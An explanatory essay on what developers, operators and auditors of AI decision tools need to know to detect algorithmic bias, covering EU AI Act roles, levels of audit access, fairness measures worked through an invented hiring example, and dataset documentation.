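# What developers, operators and auditors need to know about an AI system, and how it helps them deal with bias

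## Roles, kinds of disclosure and measures of bias

An AI system is software that works out from its inputs how to produce an output such as a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and doctors use them to estimate the chance of a disease. Algorithmic bias is a system's tendency to treat some groups of people systematically worse than others without good reason. People who want to find and fix such a bias need information about the system, and giving it to them is usually called "transparency". The term covers disclosures as different as a two-page summary, a copy of the training data and a year of decision logs, and hardly any task needs all three.

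Most of these systems are built around a model, a mathematical function whose settings are fitted to past examples during training. The system also includes the filters on inputs and outputs, the cut-off that turns a score into a yes or no, and the people who act on the result. But checks tend to cover only the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of 58 documents on auditing AI beyond the model, cites an earlier count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

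### Developers, operators and auditors

A developer designs, trains or substantially modifies an AI system. An operator uses a system in its own work, as an employer does when it screens applicants with a tool it has bought. An auditor checks a system against a stated standard, and may work inside the firm, under contract to it, or independently.

In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official page of definitions for the EU's AI Act, the nearest term to developer is "provider" and the nearest to operator is "deployer". The Act uses "operator" as an umbrella term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others. "Provider" doesn't match "developer" exactly either. A bank that commissions a credit-scoring tool and launches it under its own name is a provider under the Act, even if a contractor did all the designing and training.

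One organisation can hold several roles at once. A large employer might build a screening tool, use it in its own recruitment and have its internal audit team check it. An organisation can also move from one role to another. The European Commission's page on *Article 25* of the Act lists the ways a deployer can become the provider of a "high-risk" system, the category with the heaviest duties. It may put its own name on such a system, modify it substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants may well have changed the system's purpose in this way, perhaps without noticing, and it then needs a developer's knowledge of a system it did not build. Davis and colleagues point out that how much modification makes a deployer a provider remains ambiguous.

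The terms for auditors are even less consistent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports an older convention. In that convention, a first-party audit is a company's check of its own products, a second-party audit is a check by a customer or another party under contract with the company, and a third-party audit is a check by an ostensibly independent body that specifically takes on the job.

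These schemes classify even ordinary cases differently. In 2018 Facebook hired a non-profit, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. Raji and colleagues give this as an example of a third-party audit. By Cen and Alur's definitions, the auditor was external but not third-party, because Facebook hired it. By the definitions in *AI auditing* (2024), it was internal, because any contractual relationship with the target makes an auditor internal. Raji and colleagues conclude that one should look past the label to the actual arrangement. That seems right, since it is more useful to know who chose the auditor and who pays than what the auditor calls itself.

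*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on the companies that build the most advanced models, would restrict the role of auditor further, to independent third parties free from commercial and political influence. But internal audit is long established in listed companies and banks, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes how an internal team seeks independence by reporting directly to the board. The broad definition of auditor covers both third parties and internal teams. It does require a stated standard, because someone who studies a system without one has no basis for saying whether it passed or failed.

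### What there is to disclose, and the levels of access

The information that these roles can pass to one another falls into five kinds.

| Kind | What it contains | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Model cards, instructions for use, technical documentation, reports of internal tests | Developer |
| Training data | The examples from which the model learned, with records of their origin | Developer |
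| Query access | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Developer and operator; anyone, if the system is public |
| Internals | Weights, activations, gradients, output probabilities | Developer |
| Operational records | Logs of real inputs and outputs, settings, versions, human overrides, later outcomes | Operator, or the developer if it hosts the system |

A model card is a short standard document that describes a model's purpose, test results and limits. Weights are the numbers that training sets. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes as it turns a particular input into an output. Gradients measure how much a result would change if an input or a weight changed slightly.

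Researchers sort access into levels, usually citing *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. For a hiring tool, the auditor might submit a made-up application and see "invite" or "reject". Grey-box access also shows some of the internals, such as the probability behind the decision, so the auditor can tell a narrow rejection from a clear one. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and can train it further.

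Outside-the-box access covers a model's training data, source code, documentation and internal test results, and is separate from the scale that runs from black-box to white-box access. An auditor who has all of a model's weights still cannot look up who was in the training data. Outside-the-box access also varies greatly in depth. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor would learn much less from a model card than from comprehensive records of training and testing.

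"Grey-box" has a second meaning in the literature. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which is about investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong, uses the term for an investigator who has the logs, prompts, settings and records of the system's actions but none of the model's internals. The typical case is a company that runs a model bought from someone else. An auditor who can see output probabilities but no logs therefore has grey-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, while an operator with complete logs but no probabilities has it as Dehghantanha and Homayoun define it, and the two may have no information in common. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also define "white-box" more broadly, to include the training data. From here on, "grey-box" means access to some of the model's internals, and "operational records" means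 the operator's logs and settings.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that, under either vocabulary, access depends on what someone can obtain, not on their job title. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe common arrangements in which internal teams have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and academics, campaigners and users have black-box access. A regulator's access may fall anywhere between grey-box and white-box.

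### Where algorithmic bias comes from

The definition of bias above includes the phrase "without a good reason", which requires a judgement that no calculation can supply. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Statistics can show that a system treats two groups differently, but whether the difference is wrong depends on the system's purpose, the law and ordinary morality. The law restricts unequal treatment based on certain characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity, which are called protected attributes.

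The causes of bias are easier to deal with, and the best known is unrepresentative data. A model trained on few examples from a group has little from which to learn what a good candidate or a sick patient looks like in that group. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that people who evaluate models often overlook how the developer collected the data and whether it represents different social groups well.

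A badly chosen target causes harm even when the data covers everyone. The target is what the model learns to predict, and it is often a stand-in for what people care about. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) describes the risk tools as estimating the probability of "future arrest". Arrests depend on where the police look as well as on what people do. If the police look harder in some neighbourhoods, a model can predict arrests perfectly and still overstate the risk that people who live there will commit crimes. An employer that trains a model on managers' past ratings has the same problem if the managers were unfair.

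Proxies are features that carry information about a protected attribute without naming it. A postcode can reveal ethnicity, and a gap in employment can suggest motherhood. Deleting the protected attribute from the data therefore does not necessarily remove bias. In the mathematical model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the scoring rule never sees which group a person belongs to, but they note that it can still be biased. In the extreme case, no two people from different groups share the same features, so the features identify the group completely.

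Finally, an operator can introduce bias by using a sound system in a setting it wasn't built for. A tool trained on applicants for office jobs may rank warehouse applicants badly, and worse for some groups than for others. The setting can also change after the tool is deployed, as the mix of applicants shifts or people learn what raises their ranking. Developers can see little of this source of bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, states in its preamble that bias can result from the actions of deployers as well as providers.

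### An invented example

In this example, an employer uses a hiring tool to screen applicants from two groups, A and B. The employer and all the numbers are made up. "Qualified" means that the person could do the job, and we assume that everyone's true status is known.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 100 |
| Selected by the tool | 400 | 56 |
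| Selected and qualified | 350 | 50 |
| Selected but unqualified | 50 | 6 |
| Rejected though qualified | 150 | 50 |
| Rejected and unqualified | 450 | 94 |

Five common measures of fairness come straight out of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | selected ÷ applicants | 40% | 28% |
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate ÷ most favoured group's rate | 1.00 | 0.70 |
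| True positive rate | qualified people selected ÷ all qualified people | 70% | 50% |
| False positive rate | unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people | 10% | 6% |
| Precision | qualified people selected ÷ all people selected | 87.5% | 89.3% |

Group B is plainly at a disadvantage by selection rate. At A's rate of 40%, the tool would have selected 80 people from B instead of 56. The true positive rate is stronger evidence of a disadvantage because it compares only people who can do the job. A qualified applicant from A has a 70% chance of being selected, compared with 50% for a qualified applicant from B. At A's true positive rate, the tool would have selected 20 more qualified people from B.

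Precision gives the opposite impression. Of the people the tool sends forward, 87.5% from A and 89.3% from B are qualified, so a manager who meets only the selected candidates will think the tool works equally well for both groups, or very slightly better for B. The small difference means little, because precision would have been 87.5% in both groups if 49 of the 56 people selected from B had been qualified instead of 50.

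B's lower false positive rate can be seen as favoring B or as disadvantaging it. The employer may count a false positive as a mistake, so the tool makes fewer of these mistakes with B. But a false positive benefits an unqualified applicant, and unqualified applicants in B get that benefit less often. In a courtroom, a false positive instead harms the person by wrongly marking them as dangerous.

The totals don't show any of these gaps. Across all 1,200 applicants the true positive rate is 400 out of 600, or about 67%, which describes group A fairly well and group B badly. This is why people call for disaggregated results, meaning separate figures for each group. According to Raji and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST tested commercial face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, so it missed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American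 people up to 100 times more often than white men.

The measures also require different information. Selection rates can be computed from only the decisions and each person's group. Precision also requires data on how the selected people turned out, which an employer has after some months. The true and false positive rates require knowing whether the people the tool turned away would have done well in the job, and employers seldom find that out. This employer would therefore probably see its precision figures, in which nothing looks wrong, long before its true positive rates.

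### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The best-known dispute over such measures concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct, but ProPublica had compared false positive rates while Northpointe had compared precision.

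Chouldechova showed that the two findings belong together. The argument needs one more quantity, the base rate *p*, which is the share of a group that is truly positive: the qualified among applicants, or the reoffenders among defendants. A fraction *p* × TPR of the group is both positive and selected, where TPR is the true positive rate. For each such person the tool also selects (1 − precision) ÷ precision people who are negative, because that is what precision means. Dividing by the negative share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

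FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × TPR

In group A of the hiring example, this comes to 1 × (0.125 ÷ 0.875) × 0.70, which is 10%, as expected. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, every term on the right is the same except *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose instead that only 60 of the 200 applicants in B (30%) were qualified, and that the employer wanted B's figures to match A's. To match the true positive rate of 70%, the employer would select 42 of the 60. Selecting 6 of the 140 unqualified applicants as well would match A's precision of 87.5%, but the false positive rate would be 4.3%, compared with 10% in A. The employer could raise that rate to 10% by selecting 14 unqualified applicants, but precision would then fall to 75%. Restoring it to 87.5% with those 14 still selected would require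 98 qualified applicants, and B has only 60.

Chouldechova examined COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, in which 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal precision was bound to produce unequal error rates. The base rates are themselves measured from records, though, and if those records reflect policing as well as crime, part of the difference between the two groups comes from the badly chosen target described earlier.

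Kleinberg and colleagues reached a similar result for scores that have not yet been turned into decisions. They set three conditions. A score should be calibrated within each group, so that about 60% of the people in each group who get a score of 0.6 are truly positive. The average score of truly positive people should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of truly negative people. They proved that all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even for the conditions to hold approximately, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal. The result applies whether an algorithm or a person assigns the scores.

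When groups differ in their share of qualified people, the error rates and precision cannot all be equal across groups unless prediction is perfect. Chouldechova's formula allows one exception, a tool that misses some qualified people but never selects an unqualified one, so that its false positive rate is zero in every group. Real screening tools do select some unqualified people. Moving the cut-off does not solve the problem either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two equal groups with base rates of 50% and 30% and a calibrated score, and the gap in error rates remains at every cut-off.

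*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) points out that the theorems apply every criterion to a single output, whereas many systems produce both a score and a decision. Such a system can have calibrated scores and also make decisions with equal error rates across groups. This only partly resolves the conflict, because precision among the people selected will still generally differ between groups, and an employer or a judge may care about that difference.

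So somebody has to choose a measure, and the choice depends on the harm an error does and who suffers it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates (a false negative is a positive case that the tool misses) for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for decisions to detain people, and calibration for a score that a doctor will interpret. An auditor told only to "check for bias" could have passed or failed COMPAS on the same data, depending on the measure used.

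In the hiring example, half of the applicants in each group are qualified, so the base rates are equal and a gap between the groups is not mathematically unavoidable. If the tool had selected 70 qualified and 10 unqualified people from B, all five measures would have been the same for both groups. These counts are not enough to determine whether the applications contain good enough information for the tool to do that.

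## Matching information to the decisions each role makes

An employer considering buying the hiring tool would do better to start from what it has to decide and work out what information it needs for that. If it instead asked the developer for documents, training data, query access, internals and other customers' logs, and got them all, its personnel department would have model weights that nobody there can interpret, and might still not know how often the tool rejects qualified people from group B.

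In *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020) recommend that a team find out what readers need before writing a FactSheet, which is a collection of facts about a model's development, testing and deployment. For an imagined reader called Carmen, who validates models, the team's questions include what she does now, what decisions she will make with the information and how much data science she knows. In *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022) list readers as different as data scientists, risk officers, regulators and the people a system affects.

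The question about Carmen's decisions can lead further, in four steps:

1. List the decisions that the role has to take, with the options. "Understand the system" is not a decision, but "release the tool, hold it back, or release it for office jobs only" is.
2. Write down the claims on which each decision rests. A claim belongs on the list only if the decision would change should the claim prove false.
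3. For each claim, find the least intrusive evidence that would settle it. Evidence settles a claim if it would probably have looked different had the claim been false. It is intrusive to the extent that it exposes personal data, trade secrets or security weaknesses.
4. Find out who holds that evidence. If nobody does, someone has to produce it, or the role has to decide without it.

EU law already contains a version of the third step. The European Commission's *Article 74*, on enforcement of the AI Act, gives national regulators full access to a developer's documentation and its training, validation and test data, as far as their task requires. They get the source code only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to judge conformity, and checks based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets a similar order for notified bodies,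 the outside organisations that certify some high-risk systems. They start with documents and data, can then demand more tests or run their own, and get the trained model only after all other reasonable means have failed.

This order protects the developer's secrets longest. For a hiring tool, one could argue for a different order, because the training data may contain real applicants' work histories, while an auditor can test the tool with invented applications without exposing anyone. Which evidence is least intrusive therefore depends on whose interests are at stake, and one has to work it out for each claim.

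### Three decisions about the hiring tool

| Decision | Claim | Least intrusive evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: release the tool? | The tool selects qualified people from A and B equally often | True positive rate for each group, on past applicants whose ability someone judged without the tool | Developer, if it collected those judgements |
| Operator: adopt the tool? | The tool works on this employer's applicants | A trial run on the employer's own past applications | Employer has the applications; developer grants query access |
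| | The tool treats B no worse than the recruiters do now | Recruiters' past decisions, by group | Employer |
| Auditor: certify the tool? | The gap between groups is within the standard's limit | The tool's decision on each person in a test set, with group and true status | Developer, or an auditor with its own test set |
| | The employer runs the version that the auditor tested | Version records | Whoever hosts the system |

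Suppose the developer's tests before release had produced the counts in the example. True positive rates of 70% and 50% would contradict the claim, and the developer would have grounds to hold the tool back without anyone looking inside the model. But the test must include enough people. If it had only 10 qualified applicants from B, the difference between 70% and 50% would be two people, which could easily be chance.

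The employer has to compare the tool with its own recruiters, but the developer knows only how the tool performs. A true positive rate of 50% for group B is a reason to refuse the tool if the recruiters' rate is 65%, and a reason to consider it if their rate is 35%. To find out its recruiters' rate, the employer may have to pay someone to reassess a sample of old applications, including rejected ones.

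An auditor can recompute the gap from individual records instead of trusting the developer's summary, and with a gap of 20 points the tool would fail any limit below that. None of this requires access to the weights. If the developer then wants to know why the tool fails, so that it can decide what to repair, it may well need training data or access to the model's internals. A standard could also require good behaviour on kinds of input that nobody has tried, and a test set alone could not show that the tool meets that requirement.

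Under the AI Act, developers of hiring tools follow an "internal control" procedure with no notified body, so the tool needs no outside certificate (European Commission, *Article 43*, in the wording from before the July 2026 amendments). The auditor in the table would therefore be one of the developer's own staff, or someone the developer or the employer had chosen.

### Do needs follow from roles?

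Dividing roles into developers, operators and auditors is coarse. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles. Creators build the system, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, executors make decisions with its help, decision-subjects are affected by those decisions, data-subjects are the people in the training data, and examiners audit or investigate the system. An operator in this scheme is an individual who uses the system, not an organisation. At the employer, a recruiter who runs the hiring tool would be an operator, and the manager who decides whom to interview would be an executor.

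Executors want explanations of particular outputs. Tomsett and colleagues think executors are unlikely to gain much from knowing the system's internal workings unless they also operate it. Examiners want both kinds of information, and when they investigate past decisions they need the system to respond as it did at the time, which takes a lot of resources if the model keeps updating. Some needs conflict, as when a loan applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score and the lender worries that applicants will game a system they understand too well.

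The roles are hard to assign even in the paper's own cases. When a doctor consults a diagnostic system, it is debatable whether the executor is the doctor, who chooses the options, or the patient, who ultimately decides on the treatment.

In another paper, *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, the same five researchers (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) instead describe four communities: developers, theorists, ethicists and users. The researchers suggest that developers and theorists care more about verification ("building the system right") and so prefer explanations drawn from the model's inner states. Users and ethicists care more about validation ("building the right system") and prefer explanations made after the fact, such as similar past cases. The researchers concede that this division may overgeneralise.

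In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that role-based schemes mix up what people know with what they need. Creators are usually the machine-learning experts and need to inspect individual features, but an auditor with less technical training may want that detail too. "Consumer" covers both a doctor and a patient, who need different explanations. A person's needs can also change with experience while the role stays the same.

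One framework describes people's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (textbook theory), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience), and it can concern machine learning, the field of application or the wider society. Needs consist of two long-term goals, understanding and trust, with seven shorter-term objectives and five concrete tasks below them. One task, detecting discriminatory behaviour, can help a developer debug, an auditor check compliance or an applicant contest a rejection. Personal knowledge can help with this task because a recruiter who once took parental leave, for example, may see immediately why a gap in employment is a proxy for a protected characteristic, while an engineer may see it as a useful feature.

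The objection is valid against job titles, but I would not drop roles altogether, because a role determines which decisions someone has the authority to make and often which evidence they can get.

 Expertise comes in at the third step of the procedure, since evidence settles a claim only for someone who can read it.

### A survey of three groups

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups differ in the transparency features they want. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they surveyed 400 people: 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers. Participants rated the importance of 13 features, including source citations, confidence indicators and independent audits, and said whether an AI tool they used offered each one. For each feature, the researchers converted importance to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the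 percentage of people who said the feature was available, excluding those who did not know.

The three groups had similar priorities. Average importance was about 82 for end-users, 84 for builders and 83 for policymakers, although end-users rated citations higher than the others did and policymakers rated training data and audits higher. The groups differed much more on availability, so the average gap between importance and availability was 35 points for end-users, 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders. These gaps are from the paper's main text; a figure note lists them as 35.6, 23.0 and 19.4.

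Part of the difference may come from knowing where to look. Only 32% of end-users were aware of model cards, compared with 76% of builders. The survey measured perceived availability, so a feature that exists but that nobody can find counts as missing. That measure is reasonable for someone with a decision to make, but developers can't tell from it whether to write a new document or move an existing one.

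The survey also varied the task. When everyone asked a chatbot about the magnetic north pole, all three groups mostly chose sources, explanations and confidence as the most useful features. Builders then had to choose a model for a product, and the share who put at least one governance feature (such as audits, training data or privacy) in their top three rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers, whose second task was still to judge a chatbot's answer, showed no such rise. Smith and colleagues conclude that the structure of the task drives people's priorities. This fits a procedure that starts from the decisions each role makes.

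The builders' result is weaker than it looks, however, because their second list had fewer options. It left out the label marking text as AI-generated and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), neither of which is a governance feature. In the magnetic-pole question, 14% of all respondents had chosen the label and 17% the system prompt, about 0.3 choices per person. The average number of governance features that builders chose rose by 0.34. The shorter list could explain much of that rise if builders moved those choices to governance features.

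The survey is at best indirect evidence of what developers, operators and auditors need to know. Policymakers advise on rules and seldom check a system against a standard, so their answers are a poor guide to what auditors need. Operators, the organisations that use AI, were not a separate group in the survey, and its questions were about chatbots rather than tools that sort people.

### Needs that people do not mention

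Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 people who develop or use large language models at 10 private organisations for *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*. The supply chain is the series of firms through which a model passes. One firm may train a model, another build a product on it and a third buy the product. The second and third firms each need information from the firm before them.

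The information people needed varied with their roles, their prior knowledge and the colleagues they worked with. About 53% of participants mentioned the design decisions behind a model, and 47% mentioned the system's reasons for an output. Only 2% mentioned fairness metrics. Several people who deployed AI systems said they did not know what harms the systems might cause and so could not ask about them. One participant believed that making a system transparent necessarily makes its outputs fair.

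Balayn and colleagues conclude that what people say they need cannot by itself determine what the law should require firms to disclose. The same caution applies to Carmen's interview and the survey by Smith and colleagues. An employer that had never heard of true positive rates would not ask for them, even though its decision to adopt the hiring tool depends on them. Listing the claims behind a decision can reveal such a need if someone involved knows how these systems go wrong.

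One quality team in the interviews wanted to know about the end-users of its language models so that it could assess social biases, but it could not get this information from its position in the supply chain.

### The cost of too much information

People can do worse with more information, so disclosing everything does not remove the need to match information to each role's decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which several thousand participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were less likely to correct its large mistakes. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the group with the most information also made the worst predictions.

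Explanations can increase people's trust in a system without helping them judge the case at hand. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), details about how a system had reached its advice made people more likely to follow it, whether or not it was correct. If a system is right more often than wrong, such trust can still raise overall accuracy, but it doesn't help a qualified applicant whom the system has rejected.

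Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested how extra information affected people's agreement with a model built to be biased. The model predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, it was 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone would pass. Each of the 83 participants saw eight candidates, with the amount of accurate but mostly irrelevant detail varying by group. People who saw everything, including charts of each candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates, agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Of the 28 people who saw the least detail, 12 noted a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups that saw more.

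The study was small, and the groups' ratings of gender bias and of overall bias did not differ significantly. The researchers had also chosen the details to make the model look good, so the amount of information was not the only cause. Still, one line giving the share of Black men the model predicted would pass, which was zero, would have exposed the bias.

A single figure can help people a lot even when it is imperfect. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people chose between making a decision themselves and handing it to one of 10 AI systems. In one version, 4 of the systems were good and 6 were bad. All the good ones and 2 of the bad ones had a high accuracy score, so a system picked at random had a 40% chance of being good, and one picked from the high scorers had a 67% chance. People who saw the scores mostly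 avoided the low scorers and made better decisions. The scores helped less when 9 of the 10 systems were bad, since a high scorer then had only a 25% chance of being good.

Thirty people in that hardest market also saw a data-quality score, which together with accuracy identified the good system. They avoided the bad systems but handed over only about 58% of their decisions, even though the good system was right 90% of the time. Two scores are unlikely to have overloaded them, and Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may have played a part.

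These experiments mostly showed individual cases to members of the public, so they don't justify giving auditors less information. Preece and colleagues propose layered explanations that link evidence of what the system does to technical traces that specialists can open. For the hiring tool, the employer could start with the true positive rate for each group and the number of people each rate is based on, while the auditor works from the full test records.

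## What developers need to see while building and testing

An auditor can use test records only if the developer kept them, and the same is true of much of the other information about a system's bias. If nobody wrote down what a label meant, or which applicants a customer left out of a data export, an auditor who arrives two years later will not find out. Developers need this information earlier than auditors do, while faults are still easy to fix.

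Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 companies, then surveyed 267 people who worked on machine-learning products. They recruited through contacts, and partly from teams whose products had attracted bad press, so the sample may well care more about fairness than the industry as a whole. Teams that wanted a fairer product mostly focused on their training data rather than their models. Among respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more data. Yet most interviewees' teams had no process for collecting balanced data, and one data scientist said the team collected whatever was available.

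### Where the data came from and whom it leaves out

A dataset's provenance is the history of where its contents came from and what people did to them on the way. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that the people who create a dataset record this in a standard document, a datasheet, like the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The questions follow the life of the data, from the reasons for creating it, through collection, cleaning and labelling, to its uses and upkeep. A datasheet for the hiring tool's training data might include these answers, all invented:

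| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why does the dataset exist? | To train a tool that ranks applicants for office jobs |
| Who is in it? | 6,000 people whom three employers hired between 2019 and 2023: 5,400 from group A, 600 from group B |
| Who is missing? | Everyone the employers rejected, everyone who left within a year, and all warehouse staff |
| Where did it come from? | The employers' personnel systems; people stated their own group when they applied |
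| What is the label? | "Good hire", meaning a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 from the line manager after one year; one manager rated each person |
| What did the developer change? | Removed names and postcodes; entered "no gap" where employment dates were missing |
| What is it unsuitable for? | Ranking applicants for other kinds of work |

The row on who is missing matters most for group B. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on large models that learn from brain data, recommends recording what is "systematically absent" from a dataset. Here, the data covers only people the employers hired. If their recruiters used to turn away good applicants from B, the model has no examples of those applicants, and more records of hired people would not supply any. An engineer whom Holstein and colleagues interviewed had a similar problem with automated essay scoring. The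 model needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the data, and the engineer wanted to know which schools to collect from without paying to score every essay.

Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while the answers can still change what they do. They oppose automating the datasheet for the same reason. But *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) observes that documentation mostly describes data that already exists. By then, some of the answers may be lost. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that the documentation of public datasets was most complete on uses and motivation, and least complete on collection and processing. Anyone can suggest later what a dataset might be good for, but only someone who was there, or who has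 the notes, can explain how the employers chose which records to export. A developer needs that explanation to find the source of a bias.

### The target, the labels and the features

The hiring tool learns to predict managers' ratings, which are a stand-in for ability. To judge how well they measure it, the developer needs to know who gave the ratings, what instructions the raters had and how often two people would agree. Because only one manager rated each person, nobody can measure agreement from this dataset. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) notes that datasets are often far too large to check every label by hand. The developer could still ask a second person to rate a sample from each group without seeing the manager's rating. If the two disagree more often about group B, or if the managers consistently rate group B lower than the second person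 does, the labels are a likely source of the bias.

Developers also need to know the conditions under which people produced the labels. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a proposal to document the whole process of producing data, including the labour involved, instead of only the finished dataset. For the hiring tool, that would include whether managers had a quota for high ratings, which may lead them to give a good worker a 3.

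Developers seem surer of where their data came from than of whether they chose the right target. For *AI Transparency in Practice*, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) surveyed 52 people who build AI systems and interviewed seven more, all with experience of transparency work. Of those who answered each question, 19 of 22 said they knew where their data came from, while 17 of 25 thought the metric their system optimised matched its stated goal. Research also pays less attention to such choices than to data. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 34 papers on bias in data and 13 on bias from human decisions, such as those made when setting a system's requirements.

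For each feature, the developer needs to know its source, the reason for including it and how much it reveals about a person's group. The developer can test for the last of these by training a small separate model to guess the group from the features. If it guesses much better than chance, the features contain proxies for the group, even if the developer has removed names and postcodes. The developer should also check filled-in values. If employment dates are missing more often for group B than for group A, entering "no gap" changes B's records more than A's.

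### Results by group and by combination of groups

One team that Holstein and colleagues interviewed said a carefully built test set revealed that its image-captioning system often labelled female doctors as nurses. The team traced the fault to imbalances in the training data. To build such a test set, developers need to know which groups to look for, which is not always obvious. A technical director said that people start with ethnicity and gender, but that for software that marks essays the important division may be between native and non-native speakers.

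Averages can also hide high error rates for people with a particular combination of traits. Gebru and colleagues cite a test of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men, but had error rates of up to 33% for darker-skinned women.

Suppose the 100 qualified applicants from group B in the hiring example were 60 men and 40 women, and the tool selected 38 of the men and 12 of the women. The true positive rate would be 63% for the men and 30% for the women, so group B's overall rate of 50% would describe neither. With only 40 women, the 95% confidence interval for their rate runs from about 18% to 45%. Two more even splits, such as by age and disability, would leave 10 women in each subgroup, too few to tell a real gap from chance. The developer therefore has to decide before testing which combinations matter,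 and find enough people for each.

Developers often don't know who belongs to which group. Many teams in the study by Holstein and colleagues could get demographic data only for whole regions or organisations, if at all. One team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but found it buggy and decided not to use it.

Without such tests, teams learn about bias from their customers. In the survey, 51% of respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their team found serious problems only after release. Among those whose teams had never found a fairness problem, 80% suspected they might have missed some. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025) reports that practitioners interviewed in 2022 often had difficulty fitting software for measuring fairness into their existing work.

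### What changed between versions

A version record lists what went into each release of a system and how that release performed. It complements the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues did not intend for tracking versions. In this invented record for the hiring tool, version 1.1 produced the results in the running example.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,800 people hired 2019–2022 | 6,000 people hired 2019–2023 |
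| Features | Education, past jobs, skills test | The same, plus longest gap in employment |
| Cut-off score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Test set | 1,200 applicants, 600 of them qualified | The same |
| True positive rate, everyone | 65% | 67% |
| True positive rate, group A | 66% | 70% |
| True positive rate, group B | 60% | 50% |

A developer who looked only at the overall rate would release version 1.1 as an improvement. It selects 20 more qualified people from A than version 1.0 did, but 10 fewer from B. Because the data and the features changed together, the developer can't tell from the record which change caused the drop in B. Retraining the model with only one of the changes would help separate their effects.

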